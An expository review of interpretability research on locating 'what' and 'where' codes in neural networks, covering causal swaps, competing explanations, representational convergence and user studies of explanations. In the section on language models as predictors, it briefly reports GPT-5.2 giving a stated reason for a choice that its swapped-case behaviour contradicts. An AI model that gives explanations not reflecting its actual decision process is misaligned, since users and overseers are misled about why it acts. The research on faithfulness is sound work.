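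Researchers studying "what" and "where" have an advantage here because they can draw the picture that an edit is meant to imitate. After moving a circle to position 4 inside the network, they can show it a drawing of a circle in position 4 and compare the two sets of activity. In the three-unit example, a real object in position 4 produces (4, 0, 4), while the swap produced (2.5, 1.5, 1). The second unit's value is enough to show that the swap produced unrealistic activity, because no real picture ever activates that unit.

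### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether these tests lead to a single explanation. They trained small networks to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1, and accept either. These algorithms always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps.

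One network had two hidden layers of three units, small enough to search exhaustively. The search found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the units of each subnetwork could be consistently interpreted as logical steps in about 536 ways. Another search started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 places in the network where interchange interventions agreed perfectly with one of them, including some for each algorithm.

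As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced this number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units, but the benefit levelled off after four tasks.

These networks are tiny, and the larger networks used in practice might have fewer competing explanations. The evidence so far is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that different circuits could explain the same behaviour in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but that these circuits performed the same function. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a language model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

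Some disagreements between explanations matter more than others. If two sets of units both hold location, an engineer can monitor either or both. The disagreement is more serious if, in one explanation, the network finds a location and then looks up the object there, while in another it finds the two independently. Both explanations could predict the same answers on single objects but different mistakes in a crowded scene. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the goal is to predict or control a network. Finding out what the network is actually doing requires stricter tests, such as swaps at several layers and swaps of identity as well as location.

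### Mappings that can fit any network

Another weakness of distributed swaps is that the translation into new variables can itself perform the computation attributed to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation can be as complicated as we like, almost any algorithm is a causal abstraction of almost any network that solves the same task. The proof's main assumptions are that every layer keeps all inputs distinct and can still lead to every possible output.

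The twelve scenes show why. A network with the conjunctive code from the opening section has no separate code for location, but we can still write a table that lists its activity for each scene next to the scene's shape and position. To give picture A the location from picture B, we find the row with A's shape and B's position and insert the activity from that row. The network then gives the predicted answer for all 144 pairs, even though "what" and "where" are separated only in our table.

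A simpler swap gives the opposite result. Suppose we subtract the average activity for position 1 from picture A and add the average for position 4, much as Assouel and colleagues did with keys. The unit for a circle in position 1 falls from 1 to 2/3, and the unit for a circle in position 4 rises from 0 to 1/3, so the network still outputs a circle in position 1. Whether the network passes therefore depends on the kind of translation we use.

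Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in experiments. They used the task with two names and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a complicated enough translation, swaps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible translation worked almost perfectly from the start of training. Linear translations improved roughly as the model did.

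This seems to favour linear translations, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that intuition. Networks may also store some information nonlinearly, so a researcher who uses a linear translation risks missing a real variable, while one who uses a nonlinear translation risks inventing one. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear translations because success with a nonlinear one would prove less. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) proposes that researchers state assumptions such as linearity, test at least one, and say how their conclusions would change if it were false.

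Another check is to test the translation on new examples. A flexible translation failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names that were not in its training data. A researcher could also learn the location swap from circles and squares, then try it on triangles. The swap should still work if it uses a real location code, which applies to any shape, but not if it relies on a table with no rows for triangles. This is also why the average shift that Assouel and colleagues used is more convincing than a flexible translation.

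### Brain research as a source of hypotheses

Despite these problems, we shouldn't ignore the brain. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that people who study networks should learn from the methods and mistakes of brain research. Researchers who start from a network's smallest parts and work upwards, hoping to avoid misleading theories, still have to choose which parts to record, which inputs to show and which behaviours to explain. Vilas and colleagues think it is better to state a theory openly so that others can test it.

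In one of their examples, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits are involved in processing speech, but they understood what each circuit contributes only after proposing the steps that the process requires.

Similarly, researchers located facts in certain layers of language models, but this did not tell them where edits to those facts would succeed. Vilas and colleagues suspect that a step-by-step account of how a model recalls a fact would have led to better predictions. Makelov and colleagues offer the more specific explanation that an edit can work through a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

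Vilas and colleagues recommend explaining a network at four levels, which we can apply to the vision-language model that Assouel and colleagues studied:

- The task is to report the features of a particular object.
- The algorithm finds the object's location, then looks up the features there.
- The basic operation matches a query to a key by location.
- The implementation consists of attention in particular layers.

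The idea of separate codes for location and features helped define this algorithm, which predicted what swapping the keys would do. The explanation therefore depends on the result of the swap, not on whether the brain works the same way.

They also want severe tests, which are likely to fail if the proposed mechanism is absent. The table for the twelve scenes is not a severe test, because a network with no location code passes it. That network fails the test of the average shift, so this second test is more severe. Researchers could find out how severe a method is by trying it on systems whose workings are already known, as Jonas and Kording did with the microprocessor.

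Brain research can also suggest finer distinctions than "what" and "where". Milner and Goodale's theory, for example, separates an object's position relative to the hand from its position relative to other objects. A researcher could look for a code for each position in a robot's network and swap the codes one at a time. If the network works as the theory says, swapping the code for a cup's position relative to the gripper should redirect the reach but leave the robot's description of the scene the same. Swapping the code for the cup's position relative to a plate should change the description but not the reach. If either swap changed both, the network would be using a shared location code, and the theory's distinction would misdescribe it.

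## Whether the description holds for other networks and inputs

An engineer who finds a faithful "where" direction in a robot's network will still want to know whether to expect it after the next round of training, in a network with a different design or a larger size, or when the robot encounters unfamiliar objects.

### New training runs

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, tested how much a network's random starting weights matter. They trained ten copies of each of several image networks, varying only these weights. The copies of one network, All-CNN-C, had similar accuracy, from 84.4% to 85.9%.

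The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare the copies on 1,000 pictures from ten categories. In the first layer, the copies agreed closely. In the last layer of All-CNN-C, the distances between pictures in one copy explained only 44% of the variation in another's. In a second design, the lowest figure for any layer was 71%, and in AlexNet it was 62%. Changing the random start made about as much difference as training on entirely separate pictures of the same categories.

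Most of the disagreement was within categories. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activity for each category and compared only the averages, the copies of All-CNN-C shared 88% of the variation. Two copies agreed more on how far cats are from trucks than on how far one cat is from another. This makes sense, because the training objective only requires every cat to get the label "cat". It is also a problem for anyone looking for "where" in a network trained to name objects, because an object's position is one of the things that differ between pictures of cats. The study didn't vary position separately, so we don't know how much of the disagreement came from it.

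Distances can't tell us whether two copies use different methods. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, therefore chose problems simple enough that they could work out the networks' whole calculation. One was adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The method is easier to follow on an ordinary clock, where 9 hours after 4 o'clock is 1 o'clock:

- With 30° per hour, 4 and 9 become 120° and 270°. They add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock.
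- With 150° per hour, 4 and 9 become 240° and 270° after removing full turns. They add up to 510°, which is the same direction as 150°, again 1 o'clock.

The algorithm is the same, but a researcher who looked for the 30° code in the second network wouldn't find it.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on a harder problem, combining two rearrangements of five objects. These networks used matrices (grids of numbers) instead of angles, and several sets of matrices could solve the problem. Across 50 training runs, the networks learned two sets most often, three less often, and one never. Some runs learned more sets than others. Chughtai and colleagues found the same general algorithm in two architectures and seven problems, which they call weak universality. They found evidence against strong universality, which would require the same features in every run. They still hope for a "periodic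 table" of the features that networks can learn.

Researchers disagree even about the shared algorithm. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated two of the experiments and reached different conclusions. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that solutions to clock addition that others took for distinct algorithms are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

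Whether two networks "do the same thing" therefore depends on how abstractly we describe them. Nearly any network that needs both "what" and "where" will contain both, so that claim generalises well but isn't very informative. The claim that they occupy separate units is more useful to an engineer but much less likely to hold in another run. Even Bakhtiari and colleagues' video network, which had a branch available for each role, didn't separate them in three of ten runs.

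### New architectures and larger scale

These differences might shrink as networks improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different designs, data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main measure of similarity is how many of the ten pictures that one network places nearest to a given picture are also among the ten nearest in another network. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Stronger language models, which were given captions instead of pictures, were also more similar to vision networks.

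Huh and colleagues argue that few solutions work for many tasks at once, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best one. They also note that the agreement between language and vision reached only 0.16 out of 1, that special-purpose systems may not converge, and that robotics hasn't shown the same convergence yet. The last two limits matter here because many of the agents in which researchers look for "what" and "where" are special-purpose systems or robots.

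The strongest criticisms concern measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that similarity scores can rise with network size even when networks have nothing in common. Wider layers look more alike by chance, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to search for a good match. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairing of pictures and captions, repeating the whole search, and counting only similarity above that baseline. The correlation between similarity and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a score based on the overall arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 for one based on nearest neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the best match over many layers can itself remove a trend, and that a trend remained when they compared fixed layers. They consider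 overall convergence an open question.

Comparing nearest neighbours also has a problem, because the nearest picture in a set of 1,024 may not be very similar. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched 15 million pictures instead, and agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. But pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62, so this criticism only slightly weakens the idea that image networks resemble one another.

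Some of that resemblance may come from the networks' design. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* found that vision networks resembled networks in their own family much more than those in other families, even though all had trained on the same pictures.

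### Similar geometry, different parts

Even complete convergence of this kind wouldn't show that networks divide into the same parts. As in the rotation example, the distance between each pair of scenes can be the same in two networks even though one has separate units for shape and position and the other has units that mix them.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such a difference in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. They trained 20 ordinary networks to recognise handwritten digits, and 20 more with an extra penalty that pushed hidden units to specialise in particular digits. Both kinds were about 98.5% accurate. The specialised networks were as close to the ordinary ones (0.961) as the ordinary ones were to each other (0.958) by representational similarity analysis, but a score for how the units were grouped fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The specialised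 networks also did slightly worse on heavily blurred digits, so the difference affected behaviour.

*Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) reports a related result for circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task. It used activity from the circuit for one task to repair the circuit for another, and found no link between how similar the circuits' operations were and how well the repair worked.

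Improving a network's performance may not separate its features more cleanly. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. In the network found by an open-ended evolutionary search, each part came close to handling one feature. The network produced by ordinary training had split single features into several pieces and mixed them with other features. These networks are tiny and draw one picture each, so it is a guess that large models have the same problem. But nobody has shown that scale alone would separate "what" from "where".

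*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) proves that two simple linear networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with the same representations. Networks that have to withstand noise in their weights have far fewer ways to represent a given function, so there is some reason to expect more agreement among them.

### New inputs

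A description can also fail on new inputs to the network it came from. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep. They simplified the queries and keys by keeping only the few directions along which they varied most. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalized.

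Friedman and colleagues also tried giving all the attention to the place with the highest score, and this simplification erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original network on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so it would have made the network look more reliable than it was.

The researchers found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages, though not on Java with deeper nesting. Simplifying one attention component that helps copy repeated names left 75% of predictions for such names unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in a language the model wasn't trained on. One likely reason is that a direction can vary little on familiar inputs but still affect predictions on new ones.

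The description of the additive unit from the opening section can fail in the same way. An experimenter who tests every scene except a triangle in position 4 will find the unit perfectly additive and predict an activation of 9 for the missing scene. If the unit responds especially strongly to triangles in that position, the real activation is 21.

Familiar inputs can also leave it unclear what a direction stands for. In ordinary photographs, a direction that seems to track an object's height may instead track how much sky surrounds it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures based on covariance can't resolve such ambiguities. An experimenter can test which of the two the direction tracks by putting the object low in the picture and surrounding it with sky.

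Neuroscientists' choice of test images has also limited what they could find. Early studies of the retina used bars and grids, which could not have revealed the cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

### Why agreement with the brain is weak evidence

Monkeys, people and several artificial networks all separate "what" from "where", but these systems have a lot in common, so their agreement may not show that the separation is the natural solution to vision. Designers train networks to recognise objects, which people also need to do, and they use photographs that people took. Convolutional networks keep neighbouring parts of a picture together, as the early visual cortex does, and topographic networks add a pressure to keep similar units close. Huh and colleagues suggest that networks may resemble brains because the two face similar tasks and data, and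 that researchers' wish for human-like systems may contribute to convergence.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose any network has a 90% chance of developing the split if it is universal. If brain-like conditions cause it instead, suppose networks trained under those conditions have an 80% chance and other networks have a 10% chance. Finding the split in one network trained under brain-like conditions then favours the universal account by 90 to 80, or about 1.1 to 1. Finding it in ten such networks, treated as independent, favours that account by about 3.2 to 1. Finding it in a single network trained without those conditions favours it by 9 to 1.

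### A study that would test generality

A good test would use many small agents with different designs. Each agent would see one object and move left or right, approaching some shapes and avoiding others. Researchers could train a convolutional network, a transformer with added position vectors, a transformer with rotary encoding, and a recurrent network without a grid. Training each design at three sizes, with 30 random starts per size, would produce 360 networks.

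For each network, the researchers would use half of the shapes to learn one change in activity for location and another for identity. They would then use these changes to swap location or identity between pictures of the other shapes. Suppose the agent approaches circles and avoids triangles, so it moves left both for a circle on the left and for a triangle on the right. If the first picture is given the second's location, the agent should respond as if it saw a circle on the right, and move right. If it is given the second's identity instead, the agent should respond as if it saw a triangle on the left, and also move right. Both swaps are informative because neither original picture makes the agent move right.

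The researchers should report the share of training runs in which both swaps produce the predicted move at least 90% of the time, a threshold they should fix in advance. As controls, they should repeat the whole procedure, including any search for the best layer, with shuffled labels and in untrained networks. They shouldn't count a run if its controls also reach the threshold.

An average over runs would be less informative, because a 70% success rate could mean that every network follows the description 70% of the time, or that 70% of networks always follow it and the rest never do. More test pictures can't replace more runs, which is why Mehrer and colleagues recommend treating networks like participants in an experiment. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the true share of runs that would pass.

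| Training runs | If all pass | If 70% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69–100% | 35–93% |
| 30 | 88–100% | 51–85% |
| 100 | 96–100% | 60–79% |

Ten runs are too few to tell whether a split appears in most runs or only a minority. Thirty are just enough if 70% of them show the split.

The researchers should report the share of networks that pass separately for each design and size, for cluttered backgrounds, and for scenes with a second object. They should also record whether the swaps worked on separate units or only on directions, since two runs could pass in different ways. If 29 of 30 convolutional networks passed but only 12 of 30 transformers did, an engineer could reasonably expect the next convolutional network of that kind to separate "what" from "where", but would have to test each new transformer.

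## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict a network

A description of a network can be faithful and general without helping its readers. Researchers measure how helpful an explanation is by asking people to predict what the network will do. If labeling part of an agent "where" helps someone understand it, that person should predict the agent's next move better than someone who never saw the label.

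### How the tests work

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used two kinds of test. In forward simulation, people predict a network's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the network's output for it, then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

People made each prediction twice, first without explanations and then with them, and the change in accuracy measured the explanations' effect. In the forward test, people saw explanations for different inputs from the ones they were tested on, since many explanations nearly reveal the output. The network was wrong on half of the test inputs, so people couldn't do well just by working out the right answer themselves.

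The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They made 2,166 predictions about networks that judged whether film reviews were positive or whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation:

- LIME lists the words or facts that counted most for or against the output.
- Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the output when it applies.
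- Prototype shows the most similar known case.
- Decision Boundary shows small edits that would reverse the output.
- Composite combines the other four.

Without explanations, average accuracy was 63% for reviews and 71% for incomes. The table shows the change in percentage points, with the same data grouped first by topic and then by test.

| Explanation | Reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
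|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the gains of 11.3 points for LIME and 9.5 points for Prototype were statistically significant. In twenty comparisons, we would expect about one such result by chance even if none of the explanations helped. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the other explanations may also have had modest benefits.

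In one of the failures, the network had judged a review of "a bittersweet film" to be positive, and Anchor's rule consisted of the word "bittersweet". People then had to predict the output for a version of the review with "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other changes. The rule didn't help them, because it covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet". Similarly, people can learn from a "where" label what kind of information a part holds, but not what the agent will do when that information changes.

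### Recognising what a unit responds to

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people can learn from examples what a single unit responds to. Participants saw nine pictures that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. The study covered 767 units from nine image networks and had more than 1,900 participants.

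With photographs as examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer and larger networks did no better than GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1, described earlier).

But this was the easiest version of the task, because the two new photographs were those that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. In two of the networks, the researchers also tried slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activity. Accuracy dropped sharply, and fell almost to chance when the examples were synthetic images. A researcher who names a unit after its strongest examples may therefore be unable to predict its response to most other pictures.

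### Describing an agent and predicting it

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations of an agent that played a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent attacked one of four objects on a map. The 124 participants, none of them computer science students, predicted each choice before seeing it. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing the agent's predicted gains and losses for each option, some saw both, and some saw neither.

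Afterwards, people who had seen both kinds of explanation described the agent's reasoning significantly better than those who had seen neither, but they weren't better at predicting its choices overall. In three of the decisions, they were the least accurate group, and people without explanations were the most accurate. In one of these, a participant without explanations correctly expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both kinds predicted wrongly after trying to weigh the agent's own health, which objects were enemies and how healthy they were.

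So people can explain an agent better without predicting it better. Similarly, a reader who can explain that an agent has a "what" part and a "where" part may be no better at predicting what it will do.

A more recent study had a more encouraging result but only eight participants, all experienced players of strategy games. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, showed them graphs of how one quantity in a game affects another, such as how the number of barracks affects the number of soldiers. The players had to predict what would happen a few steps later. They got 8 out of 8 answers right with the graphs and 4 out of 8 with scores for each feature's importance. Each graph described the same position as the question, so it may have nearly revealed the answer.

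### Confidence without accuracy

An explanation can do harm if it makes people more confident without improving their predictions. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 online studies with 50 people each. In some, people saw a network's identification of a bird with an explanation, and judged whether the identification was correct. The explanation was either a heatmap of the important parts of the photograph or a set of matching patches from other photographs. Depending on the explanation method, people believed 66–76% of the correct identifications and 54–67% of the incorrect ones.

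These studies had no group without explanations, so we don't know how many of the network's errors people would have believed anyway. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that Kim and colleagues hid the strength of each match, which the network uses in its decision. Some of the participants' difficulty may therefore come from how Kim and colleagues presented the explanations.

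People still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a network without explanations only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, and the 11 points applied to high-risk uses.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured both confidence and accuracy. They showed 28 people a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a related question. Participants then made predictions after also seeing GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

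| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Accuracy | 61.4% | 63.4% |

With explanations, people made only two more correct predictions per hundred, but their confidence rose by more than a quarter of the scale. The explanations always came in the second phase, so practice may account for some of the extra confidence. Some written comments show how an explanation can mislead. One participant noticed that GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The inference was plausible, but the comparison didn't determine GPT-4's answer, and the participant changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

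### Language models as predictors

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now have language models make the predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations that 18 language models gave for their own answers, for example about whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models predicted each model's answer about a similar case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

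score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the score is 5/20, or 25%. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gave scores of 11% to 37%. But about 5–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, and gave a preference for not intervening as the reason. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve.

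Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Average scores for the five model families fell only from 30–36% to 28–33%. A model's own explanations therefore contain some extra information about it, but most of the benefit comes from having any sensible argument for the answer. An explanation in terms of "what" and "where" could likewise help by making sense of the agent's behaviour, even if it doesn't correctly describe the network. *ALMANACS* (2023), an earlier set of tests with a language model as the predictor, tries to reduce this problem by testing on inputs that differ systematically from the explained examples.

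Explanations can also fail to affect language models' predictions. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers that were wrong on half of the test texts. A predictor that always gave the correct category would score 50%. Even without explanations or examples, the language models scored over 70% on several datasets, so they must have shared many of the classifiers' mistakes. Adding explanations made little difference.

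Replacing the category names with codes such as "Class_1" was meant to force the predictors to use the explanations. But an "explanation" that only revealed the name behind each code then beat every real method, even though it contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

Gains for language models also don't carry over directly to people. Hong and Roth's explanations improved the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 30 points and a stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 for people. On the questions people answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

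### The appeal of a familiar label

"What" and "where" are familiar words, and psychologists have found that names can make an explanation more appealing without adding information. In *The explanatory effect of a label*, Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) gave people descriptions of someone's odd behaviour. People found the nearly circular explanation that the person had a tendency to behave that way more satisfying when the tendency had a name.

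In *Explaining without Information*, Hemmatian and Sloman found that people rated explanations lower when the label was not in common use, whether or not the explanations were informative. *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?* reports that mental health professionals, like laypeople, preferred explanations with commonly used diagnostic labels even when the explanations were circular, so expertise may not prevent this preference.

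Technical terms can have a similar effect. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. Jargon could make explanations more satisfying but harder to understand, and people assumed that it filled gaps in the explanation. "Ventral stream" might impress readers for this reason, while "what" might impress them because it is familiar.

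These studies measured how good an explanation seemed to people, but not whether they could predict anything with it. The results make it plausible that familiar labels increase people's overconfidence about networks, but the studies didn't test this.

### An experiment with "what" and "where" labels

No published experiment seems to have tested whether the labels "what" and "where" help people predict a network. One could test this with a driving game and an agent with four attention heads, like the Atari agent described earlier. Experimenters should first intervene on the heads to confirm that two select by content and two by location.

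The labels could give people information that the attention maps lack. Suppose one head always attends to the road just ahead of the agent's car. If only other cars appear there, the map doesn't show whether the head selects that place or selects cars. The experimenter then puts a rock there. People should expect the agent to detect the rock and swerve if the head is labeled "where", but they might expect it to drive on if the label is "what".

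Each participant would study the same scenes, attention maps and moves, but with one of three sets of labels:

- True labels: each head has the correct label, "what" or "where".
- Shuffled labels: two of the four heads have the correct label and two have the wrong one.
- No labels: the heads are called A, B, C and D.

Reversing all four labels would be a poor control, because people could learn that each label means its opposite. When exactly two are correct, the labels give no information about which head is which.

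Participants would then see new scenes without maps, predict the agent's next action and estimate their chance of being right. In half of these scenes, the agent should do something a good player wouldn't, so that participants can't succeed just by predicting good moves. Comparing their results with those of another group that never sees the maps would show whether the maps help.

The table gives invented results for two possibilities.

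| Labels | Labels inform: accuracy | Labels inform: confidence | Labels only reassure: accuracy | Labels only reassure: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 70% | 70% | 60% | 75% |
| Shuffled | 55% | 65% | 60% | 75% |
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If the labels inform people, true labels should improve their predictions and shuffled ones may make them worse. True and shuffled labels should raise confidence equally, without changing accuracy, if they only reassure people.

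The study would need to be larger than most of those above. If people's accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, about 90 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Detecting a 2-point difference, the size of the gain Hong and Roth found, would require about 565 people per group.

The researchers could test the effect of familiarity by adding a group that sees correct labels in invented words, with definitions. The group with true labels would need to see the same definitions of "what" and "where". If the two groups were equally accurate but the group with familiar words was more confident, the extra confidence would come from the words.
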